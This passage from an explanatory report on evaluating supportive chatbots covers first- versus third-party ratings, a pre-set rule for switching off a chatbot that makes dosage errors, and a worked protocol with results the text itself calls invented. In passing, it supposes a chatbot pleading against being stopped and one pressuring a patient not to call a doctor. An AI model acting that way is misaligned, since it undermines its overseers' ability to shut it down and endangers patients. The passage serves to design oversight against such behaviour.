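(3 × 0.11) / (1 + 2 × 0.11) ≈ 0.27.

The averaged third-party ratings had a reliability of 0.27, so even if the first-party ratings were perfectly reliable, the two couldn't correlate at more than about √0.27 ≈ 0.52. Much of the noise disappeared when the researchers averaged over many conversations, and the chatbots' average first-party and third-party scores then correlated at 0.97. Third-party ratings may therefore be good enough to compare chatbots, but they are a poor guide to which of two sympathetic replies a particular person would find more helpful.

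Svikhnushina and Pu recommend giving priority to first-party ratings. This makes sense for questions about the user's own experience, such as whether a reply made them feel understood, but not necessarily for other questions. Someone who has just had a comforting conversation may overlook a wrong dose, and may like a chatbot for agreeing with them. The comparison also involved role-play and chatbots from before ChatGPT, and nobody measured how much mind either group of raters attributed to the chatbots. A sensible division of work is for third parties to check for factual errors and uncritical agreement, and for users to judge whether the replies felt supportive.

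### Deciding in advance when to stop a chatbot

A clinic can limit the influence of a chatbot's apology by deciding beforehand what evidence will lead it to switch the chatbot off. Suppose it tests the chatbot on 200 dosage questions every week and considers an error rate of 1% tolerable and 5% dangerous. It could commit to switching the chatbot off whenever six or more answers are wrong. A chatbot with a true error rate of 5% would get at least six wrong in about 94% of weeks, and one with a rate of 1% would do so in about 1.6%.

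Over a year of weekly tests, the chatbot with the tolerable error rate would still have about a 57% chance of being stopped needlessly at least once. The clinic can accept this if stopping means a day offline while a pharmacist checks the answers. If it would mean a month without the service, the clinic needs a larger weekly test or a higher limit. Anyone who thinks the chatbot's welfare deserves some weight can argue for a higher limit at this stage, before a particular chatbot has pleaded with anyone.

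The criterion should name the person who switches the chatbot off and require a written reason for any exception. Freire and colleagues point out that human-like descriptions can weaken oversight by making an organisation's choices look like the system's own. People in the robot experiments obeyed clear instructions, so a firm rule will probably help, but nobody appears to have tested one with people who oversee chatbots.

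A clinic can also add a decision-maker who sees the evidence but not the conversation. This person would get a table with each question, the chatbot's dose, the correct dose and any harm to a patient, without the chatbot's apologies and promises. They should record a decision before hearing the manager's opinion. If the conversation itself is the evidence, for instance when a chatbot has pressured a patient not to call a doctor, someone else would need to describe what the chatbot did in neutral terms and quote the relevant words.

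How the clinic combines the two decisions affects which mistakes it prevents. In the threshold model from earlier, suppose the manager is reluctant and stops the chatbot only when the evidence exceeds 1.5, while the second person has the correct threshold of 1. If either can stop the chatbot and both see equally strong evidence, the lower threshold always decides, so the second person corrects for the manager's reluctance. But if the manager is too wary and has a threshold of 0.5, her threshold is the lower one and the second person makes no difference. To correct both kinds of mistake, the clinic would have to give the second person the final decision. This safeguard is also supported only by an argument, and the second person may be biased too.

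### A protocol for emotional-support replies

The following example, whose results are invented, combines several of these safeguards. The developer of the clinic's chatbot wants to train it on replies to patients waiting anxiously for test results. The developer suspects that its raters reward replies in which the chatbot claims to have feelings, but it still wants the chatbot to acknowledge patients' fear.

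1. **Write the replies.** The developer collects 600 messages from consenting patients, such as one from someone who has been awake since three worrying about a scan. Each gets two replies with the same practical information. In 300 pairs, one reply opens by acknowledging the patient's feelings ("Waiting for a scan result is hard, especially at night") and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length. In the other 300, one reply opens with a claim of feeling ("I've been lying awake worrying about you too") and the other with a neutral sentence.
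2. **Plant some errors.** In 60 pairs, 30 of each type, a nurse puts a factual mistake into one reply. The mistake is in the warmer reply half the time, so warmth doesn't give it away. The nurse checks that all the other replies are correct.
3. **Assign the raters.** The developer randomly divides 60 raters into two groups. One uses the existing task, which asks only which reply is better. The other uses a new task. Three raters in each group judge every pair, which makes 3,600 judgments, or 60 for each rater.
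4. **Run the new task.** Raters first check the facts in both replies with the opening sentences removed, and can't change those scores later. They then read the full replies, answer separate questions about manner, and choose the better reply. The written criteria tell them not to reward a reply for expressing emotion.
5. **Ask patients.** The developer recruits 400 other people who are waiting for results. Each writes a message and chooses between two replies to it, knowing that a chatbot wrote both. Half choose between an acknowledgement and a neutral sentence, and half between a claim of feeling and a neutral sentence.
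6. **Measure mind attribution.** All the raters complete the short battery at the end of the session.
7. **Apply a rule fixed in advance.** The developer will adopt the new task only if raters choose claims of feeling no more than half the time, choose acknowledgements within five percentage points of how often patients do, and choose the correct reply in at least 80% of the pairs with a planted error. Someone who has seen only the results table makes the decision.

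Each group makes 810 judgments about acknowledgements and 810 about claims of feeling, not counting the pairs with errors. The developer runs the new task, finds a problem, and repeats the task with 30 new raters and revised criteria.

| Choice | Existing task | New task | Revised task | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that acknowledges the patient's feelings | 66% | 53% | 64% | 67% |
| Reply that claims the chatbot has feelings | 57% | 46% | 47% | 49% |
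| Correct reply, when the other has an error | 71% | 86% | 85% | Not asked |

With the new task, raters stopped favouring claims of feeling and chose the correct reply more often. But they also nearly stopped favouring acknowledgements, a useful kind of warmth that patients chose two-thirds of the time. The 14-point gap between raters and patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 22, allowing for some similarity among each rater's choices. A developer who checked only the claims of feeling and the planted errors would miss this overcorrection.

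The likely cause is the instruction not to reward a reply for expressing emotion, which raters could easily apply to any sympathetic sentence. Under the revised criteria, raters should give credit for recognising the patient's feelings but not for claims about the chatbot's own. Acknowledgements then win 64% of the time, close enough to the patients' figure to pass. The remaining gap is 3 points, but its confidence interval runs from about −5 to 11, so a careful developer would collect more data before relying on the new ratings.

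The patients' choices are a reasonable standard for whether an acknowledgement is welcome, but they don't show whether it helps. The developer could ask the same people a week later whether the reply made the wait easier. To find out whether the new task works by changing the influence of mind attribution, the developer would also need the audit described earlier, which randomly varies the description of the chatbot that raters hear.

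Small differences in these ratings can become large ones in training. Suppose that half of the chatbot's replies contain each kind of sentence beforehand, the penalty τ is 0.2, and the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly. The earlier formula then gives these shares after training:

| Replies that contain | Existing task | New task | Revised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgement | 96% | 65% | 95% |
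| A claim of feeling | 80% | 31% | 35% |

With the first version of the new task, about a third of anxious patients would get a reply that doesn't acknowledge how they feel. The revised task fixes that, but about a third would still be told that the chatbot has been worrying about them. When raters are nearly indifferent to a sentence, their ratings do little to train the model to stop writing it. If the developer has decided that its chatbot shouldn't claim feelings at all, it needs to penalise those claims directly, using the raters' separate answers about manner, and then check again that replies still acknowledge patients' feelings.
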